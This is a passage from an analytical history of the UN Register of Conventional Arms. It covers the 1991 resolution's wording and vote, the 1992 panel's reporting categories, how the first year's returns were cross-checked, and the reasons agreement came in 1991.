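The subjects that Egypt had wanted in the register went to the Conference on Disarmament instead. Under paragraph 12, the Conference was to work out "universal and non-discriminatory" ways to increase openness about holdings and production, which repeated the objectors' language. Under paragraph 13, its work on technology and weapons of mass destruction was to be "in accordance with existing legal instruments". This phrase protected states from taking on new obligations indirectly. It had an obvious weakness for Egypt, because Israel had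 not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main existing instrument on nuclear weapons.

The Assembly asked the Conference for an annual report in paragraph 15, but it could not make the Conference agree on anything. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan and Cuba were all members, and so were the five permanent members of the Security Council. The Conference was a natural place to send the subject, but any member that feared publishing its stocks could block progress there without having to vote against openness in the Assembly.

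The founding resolution assumes that the Register will expand but does not order it to, although Anthony wrote in 1993 that the resolution "requires" expansion. Paragraph 10 invites background information "pending the expansion of the Register", and paragraph 8 refers to "early expansion", but the Assembly ordered only reports, reviews and negotiations. It set no date for adding holdings to the Register and did not say what would happen if the experts disagreed. Anthony expected a long process, and thought governments might need several years to satisfy themselves that the existing Register had done them no harm.

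### "Calls upon" and "invites"

The Assembly uses different verbs for transfers and for everything else. In paragraph 9 it "calls upon" all member states to provide data every year on their arms exports and imports, while in paragraph 10 it "invites" them to provide background information. In the annex, states likewise "are requested" to report transfers and "are invited" to report the rest.

Neither verb creates a legal duty, but governments can reasonably expect more of each other after a call than after an invitation. If a government ignores a call, another may ask why it failed to do what the Assembly wanted, whereas any government is free to decline an invitation. The sponsors also softened paragraph 10 with the words "available" and "background", so that a state could say that it had no suitable figures or that a general description was enough.

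Egypt's amendments would have used "invites" for everything, so Egypt could demand a register that was both broader and less strict without contradicting itself. Its wording would have treated an importer that kept its purchases private the same as a producer that kept its factories private. The sponsors' wording called on importers to report their purchases but only invited producers to report their production. The objectors' complaint about discrimination therefore applied to the verbs as well as to the list of what to report.

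The early returns suggest that the verbs made some difference. Laurance and colleagues found that 78 governments responded for 1992 and that 34 of them included background information. Fewer than 34 revealed their stocks, because a statement of export policy also counted as background information. But the verbs were probably not the main cause of the gap. The panel had written a standard form for transfers, and governments generally find it easier to fill in a form than to write their own report. Many would have been reluctant to publish their arsenals however the Assembly had worded its request.

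### The vote of 9 December

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 150 votes to none, with Cuba and Iraq abstaining. The UN General Assembly voting record lists India, Iran, Israel, Kuwait, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia among the supporters, which put both sides of several bitter rivalries in favour. Malta's much milder draft had failed in the First Committee in 1965.

Fourteen of the 166 members did not vote. Some, such as Grenada and Rwanda, probably had nobody in the hall. South Africa could not vote, because the Assembly had barred its delegation from taking part since 1974. It had also built a large arms industry under the UN embargo, and a register of transfers would miss forces equipped that way. Syria, China and three of China's neighbours, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam, did not vote either.

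China's absence from the vote was probably deliberate, since it had a full delegation in New York and a permanent seat on the Security Council. In July its officials had backed further work on a register, but its government published very little about its own forces. By not voting, China avoided both endorsing the Register and abstaining with Iraq and Cuba.

A state's vote did not reliably predict whether it would report. The Register recorded China's sales of artillery to Iran in 1992, and since Iran sent no return, the figures must have come from China. Iran, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Bangladesh, Indonesia, North Korea and Thailand had all voted for the resolution but did not report for that year. Supporting the resolution committed governments to little, since they remained free not to report, while opposing it risked associating them with Iraq. The near-unanimous vote therefore reflected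 the mood after the Gulf War more than the number of governments ready to publish their purchases.

Some governments that had voted for the Register later became less willing to support it. In 1995 the First Committee approved that year's transparency resolution by 137 votes to none, with 15 abstentions (United Nations, 1995). Two years later it voted separately on a paragraph that asked for another expert report on the Register's future. The United Nations' *Nuclear Disarmament Accorded Highest Priority by First Committee Text* (1997) lists 127 votes in favor, none against, and eight abstentions, by China, Iran, Lebanon, Mexico, Myanmar, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Five of these had voted for the original resolution in 1991. Their reasons probably differed, but most of the eight bought their major weapons abroad, and by then the experts had twice considered adding holdings and production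 without doing so.

### Whether the expansion came

The 1994 experts did not agree to put holdings and national procurement on the same footing as transfers, and governments still report both only by invitation. The Conference on Disarmament did not produce the universal measures that paragraph 12 had asked for. In 1997 the First Committee was still inviting it to consider continuing its work, by 123 votes to none with 14 abstentions. The United Nations' *As First Committee Approves 10 Texts, Delegates Spotlight Rights to Self-defence* reports that in 2016 the Committee approved a text in which the Assembly would reaffirm its decision to keep the Register's scope under review. The changes that governments have made concern which weapons to count when they cross a border. *FC 2022 Update 3* (2022), a bulletin from IANSA, a network that campaigns on small arms, reports that Britain, Côte d'Ivoire,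 India, Senegal, Singapore and Türkiye called that year for a wider Register with a separate category for small arms and light weapons. This would add more kinds of transfer but would not change how the Register has treated producers' arsenals since 1991.

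## Voluntary returns, seven weapon categories and cross-checking

The Register still works much as its founders set it up, because governments never added holdings and production to the yearly request. Each government decides whether to send a return, counts the weapons it has transferred in a few categories, and leaves it to others to compare its figures with those of its trading partners. The Assembly settled this outline in December 1991. A panel of experts from 17 countries, chaired by Wagenmakers, wrote the working rules in five weeks of meetings and reported in August 1992. When the panel had to choose between collecting more information and getting more governments to take part, it usually chose wider participation. The first returns, for 1992, show the benefits and drawbacks of that choice.

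### A request without a duty

The experts who recommended the Register had considered three legal forms. A treaty would have legally required governments to report, but they would first have had to ratify it, and too few had ratified the conventions of 1919 and 1925. A politically binding agreement, like the Stockholm agreement of 1986, would have been a formal promise between governments without the force of law. The experts suggested starting with the third form, a voluntary scheme in which governments would answer a request.

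The UN General Assembly took this advice but left out the word "voluntary", which Egypt had wanted. The 1992 panel used the word only for the background information on holdings, national production and policy, not for exports and imports.

Reporting is voluntary because an Assembly resolution is only a recommendation. The Secretary-General's staff cannot demand a missing return or an explanation, and they cannot enforce the deadline. Mauritius sent its nil return for 1992 in September 1993, about five months late.

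A government that does report still has a lot of freedom in how it does so. The panel could not agree on when a transfer takes effect, so each government applies its own rule and may explain it if it wishes. The panel also did not list the models in each category, though the negotiators of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had done so. A government that sells a light aircraft with fittings for bombs therefore decides for itself whether it has sold a combat aircraft.

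The Assembly's wording, which left out "voluntary", may have done some good by letting supporters treat a failure to report as a fault. Egypt's wording would have reminded every government that it could ignore the request. Laurance and colleagues write about "compliance" with the Register, a word that suits a duty better than a request. In December 1991 Lithuania's delegate warned the Assembly that his country might be unable to meet the Register's requirements, because many Soviet troops were still there without its consent. Lithuania nevertheless reported its imports for 1992, 15 armoured vehicles and two light frigates from Russia.

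In his 1993 article, Laurance expected many governments to report even though they were not required to, partly because the Register suited them better than export controls would. He also thought a government that had once given detailed figures would find it awkward to give fewer the next year, though this was a reason for some to be cautious at the start.

He recognised that some governments could not report even if they wanted to. Some had laws against disclosing arms sales or had signed contracts that kept them secret. Newly independent Ukraine had such weak export controls that he thought an accurate return "literally impossible", and the country did not report for 1992.

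Chalmers and Greene accepted that a register for very different countries had to start with flexible rules, but they saw two risks. Governments might read everyone else's figures and withhold their own. Vague rules could also increase mistrust if one government believed it had reported everything and another disagreed. The returns for 1992 contained many such disagreements, but they caused little trouble because most were between allies.

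### One tank sale on two forms

In 1992 Germany delivered 97 T-72 tanks to Finland from the stocks of the former East German army. Both governments reported the transfer, Germany on its export form and Finland on its import form. Laurance and colleagues reproduce the entries as follows.

| Part of the form | Germany's export return | Finland's import return |
|---|---|---|
| A. Category | Battle tanks | Battle tanks |
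| B. Final importer or exporter | Finland | Germany |
| C. Number of items | 97 | 97 |
| D. State of origin, if not the exporter | Blank | Russia |
| Remarks: description of item | T-72 | T-72 M1 |
| Remarks: comments on the transfer | Blank | Blank |

The panel expected everyone to fill in columns A to C. In column B, an exporter names the final importer, so that a stop in another country does not hide where the weapons went. Column C holds only a count, so a government that sends two models of tank to the same customer may add them together.

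In column D, governments name the weapons' country of origin if it differs from the exporting country. Germany left the column blank, but Finland's entry showed that the tanks were not German.

Column E, which the table leaves out, is for an intermediate location. It matters mainly for weapons that one country fits to another country's equipment. A United Nations guide to the Register (2001) gives the example of a country that makes 72 air-to-air missiles and sends them to an aircraft manufacturer abroad, which fits them to fighters for a third country. The missile-making country reports 72 missiles, names the third country as the final importer and enters the aircraft manufacturer's country in column E. The aircraft manufacturer's government also reports 72 missiles and enters the missile-making country in column D. Adding the two export returns without reading columns D and E would give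 a total of 144.

The remarks were the most disputed part of the form. Herbert Wulf, who co-wrote the assessment by Laurance and colleagues, advised the panel and published an account of its bargaining. According to him, the Brazilian and Italian experts argued that a bare number hid more than it revealed, because a light aircraft with a machine gun and a modern fighter with missiles would each count as one combat aircraft. Several experts from industrialised countries objected on national security grounds and said that a simple form would attract more governments.

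This reversed the positions of the year before. Many developing countries had resisted a register of transfers, but once it existed their experts wanted detailed entries so that it would be useful. Brazil, Canada and Italy suggested the compromise. The panel put the remarks, which one member called "very voluntary", at the right-hand edge of the form, separated from the other columns by a gap, to show that governments could ignore them.

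Thirty-one countries included remarks in their returns for 1992. The United States, Britain and France, three of the largest exporters, named hardly any weapon models, so readers often had to rely on the importing country's return for them. Britain did explain in its remarks that six tanks it had sent to Switzerland were obsolete and meant for museums. Without that note, the entry would have looked like a small addition to the Swiss army.

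The only date on the form is the calendar year, and governments can disagree about which year a delivery belongs to. The United Nations guide advises the exporter and importer to report a shipment in the year in which title and control pass. Weapons that leave port in December and arrive in January belong to the old year if the buyer took ownership before they sailed, and to the new year if it took ownership on arrival.

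In their returns for 1992, China and Pakistan each reported the transfer of 97 tanks from China to Pakistan. Pakistan added that 64 had arrived in 1992 and the other 33 at the beginning of 1993. If it had counted only the 1992 arrivals, the two returns would have differed by 33 tanks, and a reader might have suspected one of the governments of hiding something.

### What the panel decided to count

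Wagenmakers wrote that the founders had concentrated on weapons that were relatively easy to identify and record and were "indispensable for surprise attacks" and large offensives. The first five of the Register's seven categories are close to those of the 1990 treaty, which was meant to make a surprise attack in Europe harder. The Assembly added warships and missiles, which the treaty did not limit. The panel then adjusted the definitions.

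| Category | What counts under the 1992 rules | What the panel changed |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 mm | Nothing of substance |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Room for a squad of four or more infantry, or a weapon of at least 12.5 mm, or a missile launcher | Lowered the gun limit from 20 mm and included all missile launchers, where the Assembly had included only anti-tank launchers |
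| Large-calibre artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 100 mm | Nothing of substance |
| Combat aircraft | Aircraft designed, equipped or modified to attack targets | Added versions for electronic warfare and reconnaissance, and left out unarmed basic trainers |
| Attack helicopters | Armed helicopters with an integrated aiming system | Added helicopters with unguided weapons or weapons against submarines |
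| Warships | At least 750 tonnes, or smaller ships with missiles or torpedoes that reach at least 25 km | Lowered the limit from 850 tonnes and added the smaller ships |
| Missiles and missile launchers | A range of at least 25 km | Added unguided rockets and left out ground-to-air missiles |

The experts disagreed even about how much they were allowed to change. China and Egypt, along with most developing countries, wanted to add weapons to the list. France, Britain and the United States thought the panel should stay close to the Assembly's text. The panel approved its report by consensus, so every change needed everyone's agreement, and Wulf records that the bargaining went on until the last day.

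The Chinese expert wanted to include refuelling, command and early-warning aircraft because they help an air force attack at long range. The panel rejected this, except for the versions of combat aircraft listed in the table. A country could therefore import tankers that doubled the range of its bombers, and neither the importer nor the exporter would be expected to report them.

Most fast attack craft weigh about 250 tonnes or less, and countries buy more of them than of larger warships. The British expert, with American support, argued against counting them because governments would report their missiles anyway and could treat the boats as platforms. A majority wanted to count the boats, and the panel did so. Wulf considered this the panel's most far-reaching change.

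The panel left out ground-to-air missiles after China proposed excluding all defensive missiles. Most members could accept this, since such missiles are for shooting down attackers and few then had a range of 25 km or more. The reasoning is open to question, because an army protected from aircraft can also advance more safely. Oddly, according to the United Nations guide, an anti-aircraft missile with the necessary range counts if it is on a ship but not if it is on a truck.

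Britain and the United States insisted that governments report missiles and missile launchers as a single number. The panel had to explain this with an example, in which a country that imports 6 launchers, 100 missiles for them and 500 missiles for its aircraft or ships enters 606. Wulf compares this to adding apples and pears, but does not say why the two governments wanted it. They may have wanted to conceal how many missiles each launcher had. In a paper for a UN workshop in January 1993, the Australian government said that most defence departments would refuse to share certain facts, including their stocks of sensitive items such as missiles.

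The combined number made this the least informative category. In the returns for 1992, the United States reported sending 1,212 items to Bahrain and 1,164 to Turkey, without saying what they were. Laurance and colleagues concluded that the items sent to Bahrain were mostly artillery rockets, because Bahrain had no use for more than a handful of long-range missiles. They could not be sure what Turkey had received.

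The panel also left out spare parts, components and upgrade kits, which can make old weapons much more dangerous. It wanted a register that most countries could contribute to in its first two years, and few governments could have kept track of every gun barrel and radar. Wagenmakers warned that too much detail would keep readers from "seeing the forest for the trees". A country could import a tank as a complete set of parts and assemble it at home, and according to the United Nations guide, neither the exporter nor the importer strictly needs to report such a kit.

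Not every government followed these limits in the first year. Egypt listed tank compartments from the United States without giving a number, and Sweden reported sections of a submarine for Australia. Governments that wanted to be open had trouble reporting the trade in parts on a form meant for whole weapons.

The Register also leaves out prices, since its subject is military capability. Laurance and colleagues add that financial data lay outside the resolution's mandate. They accept that this omits some evidence of a government's intentions, namely how much it is willing to spend.

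Recording deliveries rather than orders left out still more information. In 197 of the 418 deals on SIPRI's list for 1992, almost half, the customer had placed an order but received nothing that year. A neighbouring state relying only on the Register would not have learned of these purchases until the weapons arrived.

### Checking without inspectors

Neither the Assembly nor the panel used the word "verification". The panel assigned the UN's disarmament office to receive the returns, store them in a database and compile a yearly report. The UN Secretariat estimated that this would require three extra staff, at about $228,000 a year, and $50,000 to set up the computer system. That budget would not have covered inspectors or analysts.

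The founders relied on two governments reporting the same transfer rather than on inspection. They considered having a consultative body compare the returns and settle differences before publication. According to Ian Anthony of SIPRI, they rejected the idea because they saw the self-checking procedure as one of the Register's most interesting features. This makes sense if two independent reports are worth more than one agreed report, because settling differences in private would remove the evidence that something needed explaining. For the same reason, Laurance and colleagues feared that exporters and importers might begin to agree on their figures before submitting them.

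Wagenmakers argued for leaving the questions to governments because states might regard inquiries from an independent body as discriminatory and stop taking part, whereas one government asking another was ordinary diplomacy. But no government has to ask, and a supplier has little reason to embarrass a customer over unreported tanks. A hostile neighbour that does ask may not get an answer.

The other safeguard is publication, which rests on a single sentence in paragraph 5 of the resolution's annex. It requires the Secretary-General to give the Assembly a yearly report of the data, with an index of the background information. These reports are public, so researchers and journalists could see the figures as well as governments. Some online copies of the resolution, including the one on the Federation of American Scientists website, end at paragraph 4, which opens the Register only to "representatives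 of Member States". Anyone who reads only those copies will think that the Register is for governments alone.

This was more than governments had accepted in their European agreements, and Anthony wrote in 1993 that the reason for the "uncharacteristic step" was unknown. One plausible explanation is that governments expected to reveal little, since many people assumed that the arms trade was already public knowledge. Publication also suited a register that had no analysts, because outsiders would compare the returns at no cost to the UN.

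Wagenmakers saw a further benefit in official figures, which delegates could cite in formal UN debates. UN rules did not allow delegates to introduce data from private institutes such as SIPRI in those debates. A delegate who wanted to discuss a neighbour's tank imports could cite the neighbour's own return or its supplier's.

### The returns for 1992

The Secretary-General asked the 184 states that were UN members in August 1993, plus Switzerland and the Holy See, to report. By 25 September 1993, 78 of these 186 governments had responded. Of these, 24 reported exports and 37 reported imports, and the rest sent nil returns, explanations or background information. Laurance and colleagues think that most of the governments that did not reply had traded no weapons in the seven categories. If so, a nil return would have taken them little effort and confirmed that they had no trade to report.

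Measured by value, the returns covered much more of the trade. Estimates based on SIPRI's figures put the reporting countries' share at 98 per cent of the year's exports and about 65 per cent of its imports. Among the main exporters, only North Korea and South Africa did not report.

Both percentages measure the total trade of the countries that took part, not the share of that trade they reported. Switzerland, for example, raised the export figure by taking part, but it sent a nil return for a year in which SIPRI recorded Swiss deliveries of military aircraft. The import figure is even less exact, because SIPRI's total included weapons outside the seven categories and weapons that countries built under foreign licences.

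Participation was weakest in the Middle East, the region whose war had prompted the Register. All fifteen of the largest importers in the industrialised world reported, but in the Middle East only Egypt, Israel and Libya did. Libya, then under a UN arms embargo, sent a nil return. Oman sent only an explanatory note and Qatar only background information. However, Belarus and Russia reported exporting 11 tanks to Oman, and Brazil reported exporting 384 artillery rockets to Qatar.

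To test the cross-checking, Laurance and colleagues combined the export and import returns into one list of 192 transfers and checked whether both governments had reported each one. They counted two reports as matching if the numbers were within 15 per cent of each other, so France's report of 26 guns exported to Singapore matched Singapore's report of 24.

| Result | Transfers | Example |
|---|---|---|
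| Both governments reported about the same number | 51 | Italy and New Zealand each reported six MB-339C aircraft |
| Both reported, but the numbers differed | 17 | The United States reported 492 tanks for Greece, and Greece reported 347 |
| The other government took part but did not list the transfer | 73 | Germany reported a submarine for South Korea, and South Korea did not |
| The other government did not take part | 51 | Bulgaria reported 210 artillery pieces for Syria |

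These figures, from the detailed chapter on the first year, add up to 192. The book's summary gives 126 transfers without a second report, which would bring the total to 194. The detailed table gives 73 and 51, or 124, so the summary is probably wrong. The chapter's text also gives 67 transfers that the other government failed to list, where its table has 73. The counts are therefore reliable only to within a few transfers, which does not affect the result that about a quarter matched.

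Wider participation would have solved only part of the problem. In 141 of the 192 cases both governments had taken part, but their reports matched in only 51 of those. Most of the missing reports came from governments that had sent a return but omitted the transfer.

Few of these gaps look like deliberate concealment. South Korea did not report its German submarine because the ship was still on sea trials in European waters, under a German flag, at the end of 1992. Germany counted the transfer from the signing of the documents that year, but South Korea's navy did not commission the submarine until January 1993. Germany also reported sending Britain 888 test rockets that Britain did not list, although both governments reported the other 6,888 rockets. Britain had no obvious reason to hide 888 rockets after reporting 6,888.

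Cross-checking could verify 90 per cent of the 1,733 tanks in the returns, according to the study's summary. That share includes 1,241 tanks, about 72 per cent of the total, for which both governments confirmed a transfer but disagreed on its details, usually the number. The two governments' reports matched for only 329 tanks, or 19 per cent.

Most of the disputed tanks were American. The United States reported sending 577 to Turkey, which reported receiving 416, and 492 to Greece, which reported 347. Greece and Turkey were both members of NATO, the Western military alliance, but also old rivals. Turkish officials relying on the suppliers' returns would have counted 592 tanks going to Greece in 1992, including 100 from the Netherlands, while Greece's own return listed 447. Greece and Turkey also exchanged data and accepted inspections under the 1990 treaty, so the difference of 145 tanks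 mattered less than it would have between two rivals outside Europe, who would have had only the Register.

The paper attributes these gaps mainly to differences in procedure and reports no evidence that any government lied. This is reasonable, since the United States had nothing to gain from exaggerating its deliveries to an ally. But a disagreement about the date of a delivery can produce the same pair of numbers as a false report, so the returns alone could not have exposed a government that lied carefully.

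Having both the exporter and the importer report was more useful when one of them did not report the transfer. South Africa said in a note that it could not report arms exports because it was under a UN embargo, but Peru reported importing four armoured troop carriers from South Africa. Bolivia reported 54 Chinese artillery pieces that China had not listed among its exports. In all, only the importer reported 33 of the 192 transfers.

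Cross-checking cannot detect a transfer that neither side reports. SIPRI recorded deliveries of weapons-capable trainer aircraft from Switzerland to Thailand, from Brazil to Colombia and from Czechoslovakia to Egypt. Thailand sent no return. The other governments did, but they left these aircraft out, probably because they had decided that a trainer was not a combat aircraft. Such aircraft have been used in combat, and Laurance and colleagues note that Iraq had used Swiss trainers in an armed role. Governments had hoped the Register would improve on private researchers' figures, but its readers could learn of these deliveries only from those researchers.

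The first year did produce some information that those researchers lacked. France reported 175 artillery pieces for Saudi Arabia, a sale it had not previously disclosed, and Bulgaria reported 210 guns for Syria, which were also new to SIPRI. In both cases the exporter reported the sale and the Middle Eastern buyer did not, so the Register's best results on the region came from exporters.

According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 175 member states have reported at least once, though some did so in only one year.

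## Why agreement came in 1991 and not earlier

The Register required little of governments, which made it easy to accept, but its modest terms cannot fully explain why 150 governments voted for it in 1991. In 1976 most of the Assembly voted to avoid deciding on a proposal for a factual study of arms transfers, which would have required even less because governments would not have had to report any weapons.

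Chalmers and Greene give the usual explanation, that a register became politically possible only once the cold war had ended and the Gulf War had shown what uncontrolled arms transfers could lead to. Two other possible explanations are that the UN had been working on the subject since 1988 and that exporters and importers both wanted to avoid stronger controls. Any explanation has to account for the form of the agreement as well as its date, since governments alarmed by a war could also have chosen an embargo, a sellers' cartel or limits on arsenals.

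### What the war changed

The work of the UN's group of experts can be roughly compared before and after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The group met twice before the invasion and twice afterwards, with the same mandate and largely the same members. Before the invasion its chairman, Plaja, had pointed to smaller steps in case a general register proved too difficult. A year later the group unanimously recommended a general register. The comparison is imperfect because the group had a new chairman and Europe had also changed. East and West Germany united in October 1990, and in November the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty limiting their conventional forces.

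Votes in the Assembly moved in the same direction. In December 1988 it ordered the study by 110 votes to 1, with 38 abstentions. Supporters made up 69 per cent of the membership, compared with 90 per cent for the Register three years later. Only nine states joined the UN in between, so new members explain few of the 40 extra votes. Afghanistan, Algeria, Angola and Bahrain abstained in 1988 but are recorded as voting for the Register in 1991. Bahrain, a small Gulf monarchy close to Kuwait, had an obvious reason to change its vote. Iraq did not threaten the other three, so something besides the war probably influenced them. The texts also differed. The 1988 resolution urged governments to consider tighter controls on arms transfers, which a country dependent on imports might dislike more than a request for data.

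The war also led the G7 leaders to blame the invasion on excessive holdings of weapons, when they could have blamed Iraq's debts, its quarrel with Kuwait over oil and borders, or their own failure to warn Saddam Hussein. Laurance and colleagues describe an unprecedented international consensus that accumulations of advanced weapons can be a major factor in the outbreak of war. Without that consensus, a measure on weapons would not have looked like an answer to the invasion.

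The war does less to explain why governments chose a register. Outsiders already knew roughly what weapons Iraq had bought, and the purchases they had missed were mostly of kinds the Register does not cover. The governments nearest to the fighting were among the least willing to disclose their own purchases. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia voted for the Register and then submitted no report for 1992. The war seems to have done more to make it awkward to oppose openness than to persuade governments to practise it.

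### The end of the cold war

During the cold war, the United States and the Soviet Union armed rival clients, so a list of arms deliveries would have shown how each was competing with the other. Rotfeld, SIPRI's director, wrote in his foreword to the assessment by Laurance and colleagues that the end of the cold war allowed governments to release substantive information about arms transfers. Laurance wrote in 1993 that the East-West dimension had disappeared, and that transfers of the weapons the Register covered were likely to affect few conflicts directly. Reporting therefore carried little risk for most states.

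The change in Soviet policy fits this argument. In August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, sent the UN Secretary-General proposals for restricting international arms sales, which a member of the House of Lords raised that December (Hansard, 1990). By 13 November 1991 the Soviet Union was sponsoring the draft resolution on the Register with Britain and France (UN General Assembly catalogue).

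The climate for agreement began to improve well before Iraq invaded Kuwait, in the mid-1980s according to the United Nations study. On 7 December 1988, the General Assembly ordered that study and adopted a resolution on military information by 130 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. The resolution refers to an "emerging trend towards greater openness in military matters" (UN General Assembly 1989). On the same day, Mikhail Gorbachev told the Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000.

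The end of the cold war only partly explains the timing, because the superpowers were not the main obstacle in earlier decades. Herbert Wulf, in an article that Laurance and colleagues reprint, writes that Denmark's 1968 draft never came to a vote because of opposition mainly from the non-aligned countries, which belonged to neither bloc. They objected that a register of transfers would expose countries that imported arms but not those that produced their own. The end of the cold war did not remove that objection. After the vote in December 1991, delegates from Pakistan, North Korea, Algeria, Iran, Singapore, Syria and Uganda put reservations on the record. Wulf thinks these owed as much to regional rivalries as to any dispute between rich and poor countries, since Pakistan wanted India's arms production registered and North Korea wanted South Korea's.

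Wulf argues that the importers were won over by a change to the text inviting states to report their holdings and national production. This cannot be the whole explanation, because an amendment to include production had not saved the proposal for a study in 1976. By 1991 the importers had also become more willing to discuss arms transfers. Wagenmakers notes that the leaders of the non-aligned countries, meeting in Belgrade in 1989, had asked for arms transfers to be considered together with the reduction of international tensions.

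IDSA offers a more suspicious reading, that the Register was at first seen as a strategic step against the arms suppliers of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. American attitudes give this some support, since Wulf says the controls Washington wanted were on Soviet exports. But it fits the events of 1991 poorly. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July, and by November the Soviet Union and five of its former allies were sponsors, while the United States was not.

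The end of the cold war removed an obstacle to agreement, and it also helped to produce the shock of the Gulf War. In November 1990 the Security Council authorised force against Iraq, with the Soviet Union voting in favour. Ten years earlier Moscow might well have vetoed such a resolution against one of its largest arms customers, and governments would then have faced a disputed regional war with no UN-backed victory.

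### Hurd's claim and the work already done

In December 1991 Hurd said that the Register followed "directly" from Major's Luxembourg initiative (Hansard). This does not fit the account his own government had given a year earlier. On 6 December 1990, four months before the Luxembourg meeting, the Earl of Caithness answered the question about Shevardnadze's letter by telling the Lords that Britain had co-sponsored the 1988 resolution and was playing a full part in the resulting study (Hansard). He did not mention a British proposal for a register.

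The UN General Assembly traced the Register to the UN's earlier work, recalling its 1988 resolution and welcoming the experts' study in the preamble to resolution 46/36 L. Wagenmakers wrote that the European and Japanese proposal "did not come as a bolt from the blue". In May 1990, three months before Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all members, had agreed that restraint and greater openness in arms transfers could contribute to peace and security. The United Nations study reprints the Commission's text.

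The study mattered most because it saved time. The Assembly created the Register a little over nine months after the fighting in Kuwait ended, whereas the experts had signed their report 31 months after the resolution that ordered it. If the Assembly had ordered a study in April 1991 and it had taken as long, governments would have received it in November 1993, after the Permanent Five talks had stalled and public attention had moved on. The experts might have worked faster under pressure, as the 1992 panel did when it wrote the working rules in five weeks of meetings. But that panel began with an agreed resolution that already listed the seven categories of weapons.

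The UN had carried out several studies since the 1970s on related subjects, such as confidence-building measures and military budgets. According to Wulf, a number of them called for a register of arms transfers, but governments took no joint action until 1991. SIPRI had published its own register every year since 1969, and Rotfeld believed that this had influenced the decision to some extent. However, the UN studies and SIPRI's lists cannot explain the timing, because they had been available for years without leading to an agreement.

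Of the two governments that started the work in 1988, only Italy carried it through, as a member of the European Community. Colombia sponsored a separate draft, the United Nations' *International arms transfers* (1991), dated 13 November. It had fifteen sponsors, including India, but only Bolivia, Canada, Spain and Venezuela also sponsored the draft on the Register. Major's initiative helped to fill the gap Colombia left. Experts cannot table a resolution, and Colombia could not commit the main arms exporters. The British prime minister could raise the idea with eleven other heads of government, including those of two large exporters, France and Germany. Hurd's "directly" is fair to the draft that the Twelve and Japan tabled, but it leaves out three years of preparatory work by other governments.

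### The wish to avoid stronger controls

Laurance argues that a register looked safe compared with plans to limit arms sales. Unlike the other explanations, this accounts for why governments chose such a weak measure after a serious war. However, the order of events limits how much the argument can explain.

Major proposed a register on 8 April 1991, seven weeks before Bush called for limits on arms supplies to the Middle East. The UN experts signed their recommendation on 5 July, three days before the Permanent Five talks opened. The Register's designers and promoters were therefore not reacting to those talks, although there had been general calls for restraint since January. The prospect of controls is more likely to have influenced governments deciding how to vote that autumn.

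Exporters' and importers' preference for a register over limits on arms transfers was probably not enough to bring agreement, because they had the same reason to prefer one in 1978. That year the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits, and delegates at the General Assembly's special session on disarmament suggested a register, but none was created. The two superpowers were still rivals, governments had not just fought a war that they blamed on arms sales, and nobody had worked out the details of a register.

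The votes are not evidence of motive, because a government that believed in openness would have voted the same way as one that wanted to escape an embargo. The embargo explanation would be stronger if support for the Register had been greatest among the states with the most to lose from limits on sales, which is only partly true. France and the Soviet Union sponsored the draft, but so did Iceland and Ireland, which exported almost no arms, and the United States held back until late.

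### Weighing the causes

The war probably determined the date. The experts would have reported in 1991 without it, because the Assembly had set that deadline in 1988. But judging by Plaja's paper, they might well have recommended something smaller. Their study made it possible to act before interest faded. The end of the cold war removed a likely Soviet objection and made disclosure less risky. The threat of controls and the concessions on holdings and production best explain why importers that had resisted a register for decades voted for this one.

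Removing any one of these factors would have changed the result in a different way. Without the study, the Assembly would probably have adopted a general statement in 1991 and commissioned a report. If the Soviet Union had still been competing for clients, it might have led its allies in abstaining, and the Register would then have started without one of the two largest exporters. Without the plans to limit sales, the Register might still have passed, but with more abstentions. Agreement is hardest to imagine without the war, because governments had left the subject unresolved for more than twenty years before it.

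### Three other shocks

The Iran-Iraq War lasted from September 1980 to August 1988 and killed hundreds of thousands of people, far more than the war over Kuwait, but it did not lead to a register. Iraq was the attacker in both wars and relied on much the same suppliers, but in the 1980s most of those suppliers were selling to one or both sides and had little interest in publishing what they had sent. Governments did act on the chemicals used to make weapons. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian troops, and in June 1985 a group of exporting countries, the Australia Group, began to coordinate their controls on the chemicals needed to make them. Governments held these materials responsible for a particular harm, but they did not connect the tank trade with war in the same way until Iraq attacked a country whose oil and security mattered to the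 West. The Assembly ordered its study of arms transfers less than four months after the ceasefire, so the Iran-Iraq War may have influenced that decision, although Colombia's main worry was illicit trafficking.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout, so neighbouring countries could blame it for the silence as well as the accident. On 26 September, a special conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy, adopted a convention on early notification. It requires states to tell others promptly about an accident that could spread significant radiation across their borders. The drafters could build on non-binding guidelines on such reports that the IAEA had published in 1985. The Soviet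 Union and the United States both signed on the first day, and the convention came into force in October 1986. Unlike the Register, it is legally binding, but governments have nothing to report under it unless an accident happens. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional.

After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered in mid-1991 that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, although it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. Those inspections concentrated on the nuclear material that governments declared, and Iraq had not declared this work. In May 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which a state gives much more information about its nuclear activities and allows inspectors into more places. The change took almost six years because the IAEA had to design and test new methods, and countries with large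 civil nuclear industries, such as Germany and Japan, were concerned about the burden on their companies. North Korea's dispute with inspectors in 1993 added to the pressure for change. Each state must accept the protocol separately, and Egypt and Brazil have not done so. Some of its requirements go further than the Register's, since participating states must report their manufacture of certain equipment, such as parts for uranium centrifuges, as well as their exports.

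The Register and the Additional Protocol both followed discoveries about Iraq's conduct, made within a year of each other. Governments agreed on the Register in months but took years to agree on the protocol. For conventional arms they already had a tested idea and an easy first step, and they had neither for undeclared nuclear work. The protocol was also much more demanding, which may explain part of the difference.

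### Conditions that can be tested

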